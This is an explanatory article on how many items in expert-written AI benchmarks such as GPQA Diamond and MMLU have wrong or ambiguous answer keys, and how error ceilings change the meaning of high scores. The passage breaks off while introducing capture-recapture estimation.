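# Estimating how many items in expert-written AI benchmarks are wrong or ambiguous

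## What an error ceiling is and how it changes the meaning of a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage a model gets right. In an expert-written benchmark, people with advanced training in a field, such as physicists, physicians or professional programmers, write the questions and supply the answers. An item is one question or task together with the means of grading it. The answer key is the reference answer that determines whether a response is marked correct. For programming tasks, the key is usually a suite of software tests that the model's code has to pass.

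Some benchmark items have wrong answer keys, and some have no single right answer. A model that knew everything would still lose marks on these items, so the highest score it could expect is below 100%. That score is the benchmark's error ceiling. The ceiling hardly matters when the best models score 40%, but it matters a great deal when they score 90%, because the missing ten points may come from questions the models can't answer or from right answers that were marked wrong.

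### How experts write the items, and why the keys are hard to check

Usually one expert writes a question and its answer, and others attempt or check it before the organisers admit it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a further filter for Humanity's Last Exam in their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in which submitted questions were tried on language models before two stages of expert review. Keeping only the questions that models fail selects for hard questions, but also for questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Then 190 sound questions survive along with nearly all of the 50, because a right answer to one of those is marked as a failure. The share of wrong keys rises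 from 5% to about a fifth, which the reviewers then have to reduce.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts a response as correct only if it matches the reference answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

To check an answer key, a benchmark's organisers need a second person who can answer the questions. One of the creators of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives a rough budget in a post on an NYU site: half an hour to write each question, fifteen minutes for each of two expert checks and twenty for each of three non-expert attempts, at almost $100 an hour. The whole set cost about $120,000. Experts are also hard to recruit, since the people with the deepest knowledge mostly have good jobs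 and don't need extra income. When two experts disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong, because specialists in the same subfield may know different things.

A faulty item has at least one of three defects: a key error, an ambiguity or a grading fault. A key error is a wrong reference answer to a sound question. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of school word problems. You have 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and are asked how many bags of cookies you have. The key had 2, the number of cookies in each bag, instead of 14. An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer or gives too little information to determine one. The same paper's example asks whether a baby in a photograph has socks on, which nobody can tell from the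 picture. In a grading fault, the grading step rejects a correct answer, though the question and the key may both be sound. The Stanford AI Lab describes a grader that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" wrong.

Test sets that predate language model benchmarks also contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used image, text and audio test sets, then asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches.

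### From faulty items to a score

Let e be the error rate, the share of a benchmark's items that are faulty. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound items, and let m be its match rate, the share of faulty items on which its answer earns the mark anyway. In a benchmark of N items the model collects (1 − e)·N·a marks from the sound items and e·N·m from the faulty ones. Dividing by N gives the observed score:

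S = (1 − e)·a + e·m

A model that makes no mistakes on sound items has a = 1, and its score is the error ceiling:

ceiling = 1 − e + e·m

Suppose a benchmark has 198 four-option items, 8% of the items are faulty, and a model does no better than a blind guess on the faulty ones, so m = 25%. About 16 items are then faulty and 182 are sound. A perfect model gets all 182 sound items and 4 of the faulty ones right, so it scores 186 out of 198, or 94%.

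The 25% match rate is a simplifying assumption, and real rates depend on what is wrong with the item. If the answer key is plainly wrong, a model that knows the right answer will choose it and be marked wrong. If all 16 items were like that, m would be zero and the ceiling would be 92%. If two options are equally defensible, m is closer to a half. A slip in the wording may have almost no effect on the score. The GPQA post on the NYU site describes a quantum computing question that contains an incorrect formula, but a physicist could still find the intended answer.

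The limited evidence on m points in both directions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, reports that eight models gained an average of 30 to 40 percentage points on items with a faulty question or key after those items were corrected. Their match rate on the uncorrected items was therefore far below their accuracy on the corrected ones. However, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers agreed with wrong labels more often than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the systematic mistakes in the data. Exposure to the items during training has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen programming tasks in training were more likely to pass tests for details the tasks never specified. A model's score can therefore rise because m rises, even if a doesn't change.

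This gives the formula a second use. If a cannot exceed 1, then a score S at error rate e requires

m ≥ (S − 1 + e) / e

At e = 8%, a score of 95% requires a match rate of at least 37.5%, or 6 of the 16 faulty items. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the 198-item subset of GPQA that researchers mostly use, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If 8% of those items were faulty, the model would have to match the key on about 54% of the faulty ones. Alternatively, fewer items may be faulty. If m is 25%, a score of 96.3% implies an error rate of at most 4.9%, or about ten items. A high score can therefore put an upper limit on e, but only under an assumption about m.

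### Two explanations of one plateau

Suppose the best models stop improving at 90% on the same 198 items, with about 178 answers marked correct. If 26 items are faulty and the models match the answer key on a quarter of them, they have solved all 172 sound items. If only 4 items are faulty and the models match the key on one, they have failed 17 of the 194 sound items. The first case is saturation, in which models score so close to the error ceiling that differences between their scores no longer reflect ability. The second is a capability limit, a plateau caused by sound items that models cannot solve. Both cases produce the same leaderboard score, so distinguishing them requires an estimate of e.

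Even a rough estimate of e can sometimes show that a benchmark is not saturated. If e is smaller than 1 − S, some sound items must remain unsolved, whatever the value of m. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, reports a label accuracy of 97.1%, based on 197 clips checked by one listener, and a best model score of 86.13%. A label error rate near 3% cannot account for a shortfall of almost 14 points. An error rate above 1 − S is compatible with saturation but does not prove it, because the models may be matching the answer key on many faulty items and failing some sound ones.

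Both situations occur in real benchmarks with similar scores. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples of fifteen older tests and counted the errors that language models of early 2025 made on the original and cleaned versions. The models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, and 20.5 errors on 270 questions from the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. These are similar scores, roughly 94% and 92%, but faulty items accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP and only 5% of those on the MMLU questions.

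Evaluators retire benchmarks based on such readings. Vals AI says it no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because performance has saturated, and the top score on its page is 95.45%. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from open-source projects, after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, drawn from tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working code. Multiplying the two shares gives an error rate of at least 16.4% for the whole benchmark. If models never passed such tests, the ceiling would be at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. But OpenAI also found that exposure to the problems in training helps models pass underspecified tests, so m is above zero there and the true ceiling is less definite.

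*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how tightly the top five scores cluster on 60 language benchmarks, relative to the uncertainty of those scores. It calls a benchmark "saturated" if the leading models are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and "stagnated" if they are indistinguishable but not close to it. Because reliable estimates of ceilings are rarely available, the paper uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, and it classes 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. This measure is easy to compute from a leaderboard, but it puts the best model at the ceiling by construction, so it cannot show whether scores have plateaued at the benchmark's true ceiling or below it. The paper warns that tight clustering at a low score does not mean that models have solved the task.

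### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The direct way to estimate e is re-adjudication, a fresh expert judgement of whether an item and its key are sound. Experts rarely have time for every item, so an evaluator gives them a random sample. Say they find 8 faulty items in 100. The natural estimate is 8%, but another sample of 100 would probably have given a different count. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the textbook error bar is too narrow for samples of this size: in their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 is

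[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 in 100 it runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. The ceiling inherits that width, and the uncertainty about m comes on top:

| Error rate e | Ceiling if m = 0 | Ceiling if m = 25% | Ceiling if m = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (lower end) | 95.9% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| 8% (estimate) | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| 15.0% (upper end) | 85.0% | 88.8% | 92.5% |

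A plateau at 90% falls inside this range, so expert review of 100 items is not enough to tell whether the models have solved all the sound items. If the observed share stayed at 8%, the sample would have to grow to about 870 items before the upper end of the interval dropped below 10%, which would show that some sound items remained unsolved. These figures assume a benchmark much larger than the sample. If the benchmark has only 198 items, reviewing 100 leaves 98 unreviewed, and the range for e narrows to about 5% to 13%.

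The sample also has to be random. OpenAI's 59.4% comes from tasks that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so using it as e in the formula would be a serious mistake.

Then there is the matter of the reviewers, who make mistakes of their own. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that the reviewer passes. Writing Se and Sp for the two, the share of items that a reviewer flags is on average

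f = e·Se + (1 − e)·(1 − Sp)

and solving for e gives

e = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that grade other models' answers. The same algebra applies to a human auditing a benchmark. Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity flags 8 items in 100. If the reviewer's specificity is perfect, the corrected error rate is 10%. If specificity is 95%, the corrected rate is 4%, because about five of the eight flags are false alarms. If specificity is 92%, the corrected rate is zero, because such a reviewer would flag 8 items in 100 even in a flawless benchmark. When most items are sound, a small drop in specificity can therefore distort the estimate far more than a larger drop in sensitivity.

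The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the case with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the standard error of the estimate is 3.6 percentage points if both rates are known exactly. If the evaluator had to measure them on 50 faulty and 50 sound items, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 5.4 points, which is larger than the 4% estimate itself. Measuring the rates also requires knowing which of those hundred items are faulty. For easy material this is only an inconvenience. A second listen in *TamilEOT* showed that three of the 197 human verdicts were wrong, and correcting them was simple. For the hardest expert questions, there may be no trusted second answer key. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three professional lexicographers picked the dictionary sense of a word in 363 difficult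 passages. All three chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time, so it is not obvious whose answers should be used to measure an evaluator's sensitivity.

Evaluators therefore use several sources of evidence about e. Re-adjudication gives the most direct estimate, though its accuracy depends on the sample and the reviewers. When experts who answer the same item independently disagree, the item may lack a single defensible answer, and some evaluators use the rate of agreement to estimate the ceiling. Latent class models, a statistical technique from medical testing, estimate both the share of faulty items and each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Patterns of model failure can also direct reviewers to suspect items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged items this way, and they included wrong keys that newer benchmarks had copied unchanged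 from older ones.

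## GPQA Diamond: expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the best models of late 2026 score about 96% on it. Estimates of its error rate run from about 3% to 26%. A perfect model would score only slightly higher than today's best if the low estimate is right, while the high estimate would mean that today's models must be matching many faulty keys. One of GPQA's creators has proposed estimating the ceiling simply as the rate at which independent experts agree with the answer key.

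### How GPQA's creators chose the questions

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA in 2023 for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This research required questions that specialists could answer but other capable people could not, even with a search engine.

An expert wrote each question, along with four answer options and an explanation. Another expert in the same field, called a validator, tried to answer the question and commented on it. The writer could then revise it before a second expert validator tried it. Three skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access also tried each question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and scored 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The budget described earlier comes to about two hours of paid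 time per question, or roughly $200.

The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* reports 546 questions in GPQA's extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in the Diamond set. The Diamond set includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. As Vals AI notes, it also excludes questions that more than one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

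LabIndex, an online directory of AI benchmarks, gives expert accuracy on the Diamond set as 81.3%. If that figure weights the two validators equally, the allowance for demonstrable mistakes let in about 74 of the 198 questions with one of their two expert answers wrong. The answer key for those questions rests on one expert's independent matching answer and a judgement that the other expert made a mistake.

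### The argument for agreement as a ceiling

On the extended set, expert validators chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In a post about the benchmark, one of GPQA's creators takes this to mean that up to 35% of the questions may contain mistakes. The reasoning is that a question probably has a single objective answer if a second expert independently reaches the writer's answer, and may not otherwise.

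Experts also get sound questions wrong, so the creators read all the validators' explanations. In 25% of the disagreements the validator had described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is almost 9%, and adding that back raises the agreement rate to 74%. (*Sanity Checks* describes the adjustment as a discount for flawed questions, but it corrects for flawed answers to questions that may be perfectly good.)

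The proposal is then to treat 74% as the accuracy ceiling of the extended set. Below 74%, a rising score means that models are getting better at science, assuming they learn to answer the good questions first. Evaluators may want to stop comparing models once scores pass that ceiling. On this view, a benchmark with many faulty items is still useful except near the top of its range. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set, and whether the ceiling was 74% or 95% would not have changed how anyone interpreted that score.

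GPQA's creator estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are objective. The upper figure takes the Diamond filter at face value, but the true share could be lower because a validator can reach the writer's answer for a wrong reason. The creator suspects that such false agreement is rare, but says this is intuition. The only way the creator could think of to measure it was to have writers and validators discuss each question together.

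Some mistakes are predictable, so models can score above the ceiling. In the quantum computing question mentioned earlier, the first validator answered wrongly, then conceded a careless error and said that a solver could find the right option by elimination. The second validator pointed out that the wording was wrong, but it was too late to fix because writers revised their questions only once, after the first validation. If experts can see through a mistake like this, models can too. The creator concludes that gains above the ceiling will increasingly come from models predicting question writers' mistakes.

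### How many faulty questions get past two validators

A range from 74% to 100% is too wide to help us interpret a score of 96%. A simple model narrows the range, or at least shows what we would need to know to narrow it.

Suppose a share e₀ of the original questions is faulty. Let r be the chance that an expert validator matches the key on a faulty question, and v the chance on a sound one. Since validators matched the key 65% of the time overall,

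0.65 = (1 − e₀)·v + e₀·r

If the two validators' answers are independent, the faulty share of the questions that both of them match is

e = e₀·r² / [e₀·r² + (1 − e₀)·v²]

Counting every unexplained disagreement as a faulty question gives e₀ = 26%. If validators match a faulty key only by chance, r is 25% and v is 79%. Then 1.6% of all questions are faulty and pass (0.26 × 0.25²), while 46.2% are sound and pass (0.74 × 0.79²), so about 3.4% of the questions that pass are faulty. If validators match a faulty key half the time, v falls to 70%, the two shares become 6.5% and 36.5%, and 15% of the questions that pass are faulty.

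Most of the gap comes from r, because it is squared. Doubling r lets through four times as many faulty questions and also lowers v, since more of the validators' observed successes must then have come from faulty questions. Whether the validators err independently matters about as much. If the writer and both validators learned the same misconception from the same textbook, the second validator adds no protection. The "shared" columns below show the extreme case, in which the second validator matches a faulty key whenever the first one does.

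| Faulty share before the filter | r = 25%, independent | r = 25%, shared | r = 50%, independent | r = 50%, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 26% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 26.2% |
| 35% | 4.3% | 15.2% | 20.1% | 33.5% |

With r at 50% and fully shared mistakes, the expert filter does essentially nothing to reduce the share of faulty questions. The non-expert stage slightly raises that share, because it removes questions that non-experts answer correctly, and those are more likely to be sound. If non-experts guess blindly on faulty questions and are equally good on all the sound ones, 3.4% becomes 4.1%, 15% becomes 18%, and the 26.2% in the last column becomes 30%. The share of objective questions could therefore be below 74%.

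These figures are crude because they ignore the questions that were admitted with one wrong expert answer and treat all faulty questions as alike. Relaxing the second assumption changes the results considerably. Suppose half of the faulty questions contain predictable mistakes, so that an expert matches the key 90% of the time, and the other half contain unpredictable ones, where an expert matches it 10% of the time. The average r is still 50%, but nearly all the faulty questions that get past two validators contain predictable mistakes. With e₀ at 26%, about 23% of the surviving questions are faulty, but a third expert would match the key on 89% of those faulty questions. A model that reasoned like that expert and made no mistakes on the sound questions would score 97.5%.

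So the filter can leave both a high error rate and a high ceiling. When two validators agree on an answer, a third person or a model is likely to agree too, whether or not the answer is right. Expert agreement may therefore be a reasonable guide to the score a very good model could get, but a much poorer guide to how many keys are correct.

### What later reviewers found

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-checked solutions for research on detecting flawed reasoning, comes closest to a full re-adjudication of the Diamond set. Twenty expert validators, 17 of whom had PhDs in relevant fields, reviewed step-by-step solutions to the questions. The project marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable because its validators disagreed with the original writers. For several of these, an original GPQA validator had also expressed doubt. The project accepted fixes to typos or unclear wording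 in seven other cases.

Seven in 198 is 3.5%, close to the 3.4% calculated above for a set that starts with 26% faulty questions and whose validators match a faulty key only by chance. The 3.5% estimate could be too low because the reviewers worked from solutions that GPT-4 had drafted from the writers' own explanations, and it is easier to accept a plausible argument than to notice that a different answer is better. If they caught only half of the faulty questions, the true figure would be 7%. The estimate could also be too high, since some of the disagreements may have been the new reviewers' mistakes.

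The research group Epoch AI, which runs many AI benchmarks, gives a higher estimate. According to the directory LabIndex, Epoch's analysis found that about 8% of the questions (about 16) might be invalid, and concluded that "at least 90% of the benchmark is valid", which means at most about 20 are invalid. LabIndex also attributes to Epoch a theoretical ceiling of about 95%. These figures are second-hand, and a question that may be invalid is not a demonstrated error, so it seems best to read the 8% as suspected errors.

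Model failures provide weaker evidence, though they confirm that some faults exist. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports two Diamond questions on which seven model runs all chose the same option against the key. A check by hand of one of these and two other questions found independent support for a wrong key in one case, an ambiguity in another, and a duplicated wrong option in the third. The paper warns that such flags are not an error rate, because models can share a gap in knowledge. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looks for questions on which more capable models do worse, and its data include the Diamond set. But it judged GPQA too difficult to adjudicate without expertise in each field, and assumed GPQA's keys were right when scoring its method.

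Two audits from 2026 report much larger numbers. The first, from July, covered GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam collection) and MMMU-Pro (a test that includes images). According to Daily News' summary, *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers, and the best models reached about 98% on the cleaned versions that the auditor released. The summary attributes the earlier plateau of 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond to the quality of the dataset, but gives no separate error rate for GPQA.

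The jump to 98% does not by itself show that the deleted questions were broken. A model at 92.5% on 198 questions misses about 15. Deleting 11 of those 15 raises its score to 183 out of 187, or 98%, even if all 11 were sound. The new score therefore supports the audit only if the auditor flagged questions without regard to which ones models failed, or can defend each deletion on its merits. The auditor published the reasons for flagging each question, which specialists could check.

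The other audit, *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), is the outlier. The independent researcher who wrote it claims that at least 26% of the Diamond set is defective, and gives 26.8% elsewhere in the same record. The method starts with "failure saturation sampling", followed by verification by two judge models, computation in Python and manual review. This process can produce many false alarms. If 3.5% of the questions were faulty, judges that caught most of those but also flagged a quarter of the sound ones would report about 27%. Without an independent measure of how often the judges flag sound questions, it's hard to give the figure much weight.

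### What scores near 96% imply

LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a leaderboard of results from Epoch AI's own runs, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in October 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 95.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 95.6%. On 198 questions, 96.4% is about 191 correct answers and 7 misses.

One-point differences between such scores mean little. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.4% in Epoch AI's runs, 95.3% at Artificial Analysis and 94.4% at Vals AI. Epoch uses GPQA Diamond as its example of evaluators running the same benchmark differently. Chance is a smaller problem for Epoch's averages, because it runs most models 16 times on these questions.

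The table applies the ceiling formula to the estimates so far. The last column gives the smallest match rate on faulty questions that would allow a score of 96.4%, assuming the model gets every sound question right.

| Source of the estimate | Error rate e | Ceiling if m = 25% | Match rate needed for 96.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent validators, r = 25% | 3.4% | 97.5% | none |
| *FindTheFlaws* | 3.5% | 97.3% | none |
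| Epoch AI, as reported by LabIndex | 8% | 94.0% | 55% |
| Daily News, three benchmarks together | up to 12% | 91.0% | 70% |
| Two independent validators, r = 50% | 15.1% | 88.7% | 76% |
| *Humanity's Last Hallucination* | 26% | 80.5% | 86% |

Any mistakes on sound questions would raise the required match rates. A score above an estimated ceiling means either that fewer questions are faulty than estimated or that models match the key on more of the faulty ones than assumed.

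At 8%, the second possibility is quite believable. We would expect a match rate near one half if most of the faults were ambiguities between two answer options. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of questions on UK public health guidance, shows a similar pattern. Its authors reviewed 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid, but they expected a ceiling of about 97% because most of the invalid questions had one wrong option that was about as good as the keyed answer. They report that model performance on the invalid questions supports this.

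If 26% of items are defective, the required match rate of 86% is harder to believe, but it is possible, since the example with predictable mistakes gave 89%. Most of the alleged defects would have to leave experts and models agreeing with the writer. Many would then be slips in wording or missing details, which might be real defects but wouldn't lower a good model's score and would do little to lower the ceiling.

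GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so exposure in training could also raise the match rate, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. A model scores the same whether it memorised a wrong key or inferred what a careless writer meant, but only the inference is evidence of reasoning.

Recent models score three or four points above the earlier 92% to 93%, a gain of about seven questions on the uncorrected set. This counts against the explanation that faulty questions alone held earlier models at that level. Some of the gain may come from better guesses about faulty keys, but if m stayed fixed, the earlier models must have been failing sound questions that later ones solved.

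Estimating the ceiling from the trend in scores worked no better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores up to December 2025, and its preferred curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92%. A curve with a different shape fitted almost as well. Within a year the best score was four points above that 92% limit, so a slowdown in scores should not be treated as a measurement of e.

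Evaluators have mostly stopped waiting for the error rate to be settled. LabIndex quotes an earlier Epoch AI judgment that the benchmark had "a bit more juice left", but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis used to include the Diamond set in its composite index of model intelligence, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* no longer lists it among the index's nine tests. This seems reasonable even if every remaining miss is on a sound question, because the seven questions left are worth only half a point each, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

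The best model misses seven questions, and the *FindTheFlaws* experts distrusted seven, but the equal counts don't show that they are the same questions. Epoch AI publishes the transcripts of its GPQA Diamond runs, so a researcher could compare the lists with fairly little effort to help check whether the missed questions are sound. If the best models miss mostly the distrusted questions, that would be evidence that the benchmark is saturated. If they match the answer key on those and miss others, the next step would be to give the missed questions to new experts without showing them the key.

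## MMLU: expert relabelling, and a test of what model unanimity finds

Researchers have already had new experts relabel thousands of questions from MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. The questions are easier than GPQA's, and a reviewer can often find the original source and look up the answer. MMLU is therefore useful for comparing methods of finding wrong answer keys. Human experts and a panel of AI models have each searched it and found rather different errors. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors both searches missed.

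### What fourteen experts found

Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources and documented little of the process. In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained pointed out questions with missing context and wrong answers. A commenter on the forum post *broken benchmark mmlu* guessed that 1–2% of the labels were wrong.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) counted errors in a sample of MMLU questions, where earlier figures had been guesses. They drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700 to produce a dataset called MMLU-Redux. The first version of the paper (2024) covered only 30 subjects. Reviewers checked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were. Next they counted the correct options, and if there was exactly one, they compared it with the answer key. They searched for each question's source,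 but judged for themselves whether to trust the answer they found there.

| Type of fault | Example or typical cause | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | It refers to an "equation 16" that is missing | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | A copying error splits one option into two | 0.44% |
| No correct option | The right answer was lost when five options became four | 0.62% |
| Several correct options | One option is a synonym of the keyed answer | 1.54% |
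| Wrong key | The key rejects "pandemic" for a virus that spreads globally | 1.42% |
| All faulty items | | 6.49% |

The commenter's guess was about right for wrong keys, but these are less than a quarter of the faults.

The percentages weight each subject by its size. A simple count gives 338 faulty questions in 5,700, or 5.9%. The weighted figure, 6.49%, is higher mainly because of professional law, which supplies 11% of MMLU's questions and had 18 faulty ones in its sample of 100. Many law questions are based on American law but don't specify the jurisdiction. The weighted figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, most of it also from law.

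Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions in 100, including 33 wrong keys. Logical fallacies had 26, college chemistry 25 and human sexuality 17. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are quite simple, so Gema and colleagues suspect an error in copying the questions from a textbook. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question ended up as option A while option D disappeared. Nine subjects had no faulty questions in their samples, although a clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%.

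Raw scores on virology can greatly understate what a model knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scored 60% on the whole subject but 91% on the 43 questions that the experts judged sound. With e at 57%, the ceiling formula gives a match rate of about 37% on the faulty questions, so even a model that knew all of virology would be expected to score only about 64%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60%.

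The maximum score on MMLU as a whole is 93.5% if models get no marks on any faulty question. It is about 97% if they get no marks on questions with a wrong answer key or no correct option, half marks on questions with several correct options, and full marks on questions with unclear wording.

In law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer keys, since a model should not be able to match the key on a faulty question otherwise. But 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 in formal logic had several correct options, and a model can easily pick the keyed one without having seen the question. Memorisation may have contributed to these scores, but they can be explained without it.

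The paper also reports large changes in model rankings once the faulty questions are removed. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B goes from 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from a leaderboard of more than fifty models and the first place from a comparison of ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. On the 43 sound questions, the best model got about three more right than the worst. So the faulty questions affected the ranking, but the corrected ranking is hardly more reliable.

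Something besides the removal of faulty questions must have caused another of the reported changes. In human sexuality, GPT-4 drops from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. At 91%, it missed about 12 questions overall, so it must have answered at least 71 of the sound ones correctly, which is 86%.

### Twelve models against the key

Expert review on this scale is slow, and evaluators would like a faster way to find wrong keys. One possible way is to look for questions on which many models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint of December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

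On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance examined the other 35 questions, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the second.

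One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. The unanimity rule's precision was 100% on the resolved cases, and would be 91% if all six unresolved keys were right. On the 35 questions that MMLU-Redux had not already corrected, it was at least 83%. If the people who judged those 35 knew that twelve models had rejected the keys, they may have been more inclined to find fault with them. Even so, all twelve models rejecting an MMLU key is strong evidence that the key is wrong.

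Recall is the share of all faulty items that a method flags, the same quantity as a reviewer's sensitivity. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 wrong keys among the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with 34 of them, so the recall of unanimity was only 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 51%. Treating the 63 confirmed flags as a complete list would put the rate of wrong keys at 1.2%, below the 1.6% that the 85 earlier corrections already establish.

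The two measures can differ this much because a single dissenting model prevents a flag. Suppose each model has a 93% chance of giving the right answer to a question with a wrong key, and the models err independently. All twelve then give the right answer only about 42% of the time (0.93¹²). Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the calculation is only illustrative, but recall can be low even when the models are strong. A model that has memorised the wrong key also prevents a flag. Yue and Vance published their data, so readers could easily check for how many of the 51 missed errors eleven models disagreed with the key.

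A looser rule would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. This produced 1,140 flags, only 84 of them unanimous. Of the flags the auditors checked, 23.8% were real errors. The paper does not estimate an overall error rate from this, since the flagged questions are not a random sample.

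When models all miss a question, it also matters whether they chose the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. There were 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and the key was correct for most of them. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong, and six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. *From Small to Large* (2026) found a higher share of suspect keys among questions that every model missed. Its twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Those judgments may repeat the twelve models' mistakes, though.

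Other detectors trade off recall and precision differently. In 2024, Gema and colleagues asked single models to find the faulty questions in MMLU-Redux. Claude 3 Opus, given relevant Wikipedia passages, had a recall of 83%, but most of its flags were false alarms. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested an automatic method on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which MMLU-Redux lists as faulty. The method flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine. Its recall of 44% was close to that of unanimity, but its precision was only 36%.

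These methods are useful for deciding which questions a human should check first, but the number of flagged questions doesn't give the error rate without an estimate of recall.

### Estimating the errors that both searches missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find marks on 20. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, then about a quarter of all the fish should be marked, so the lake holds about 400. This method is capture-recapture. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and k in both, the estimate of the total is

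N = n₁ × n₂ / k

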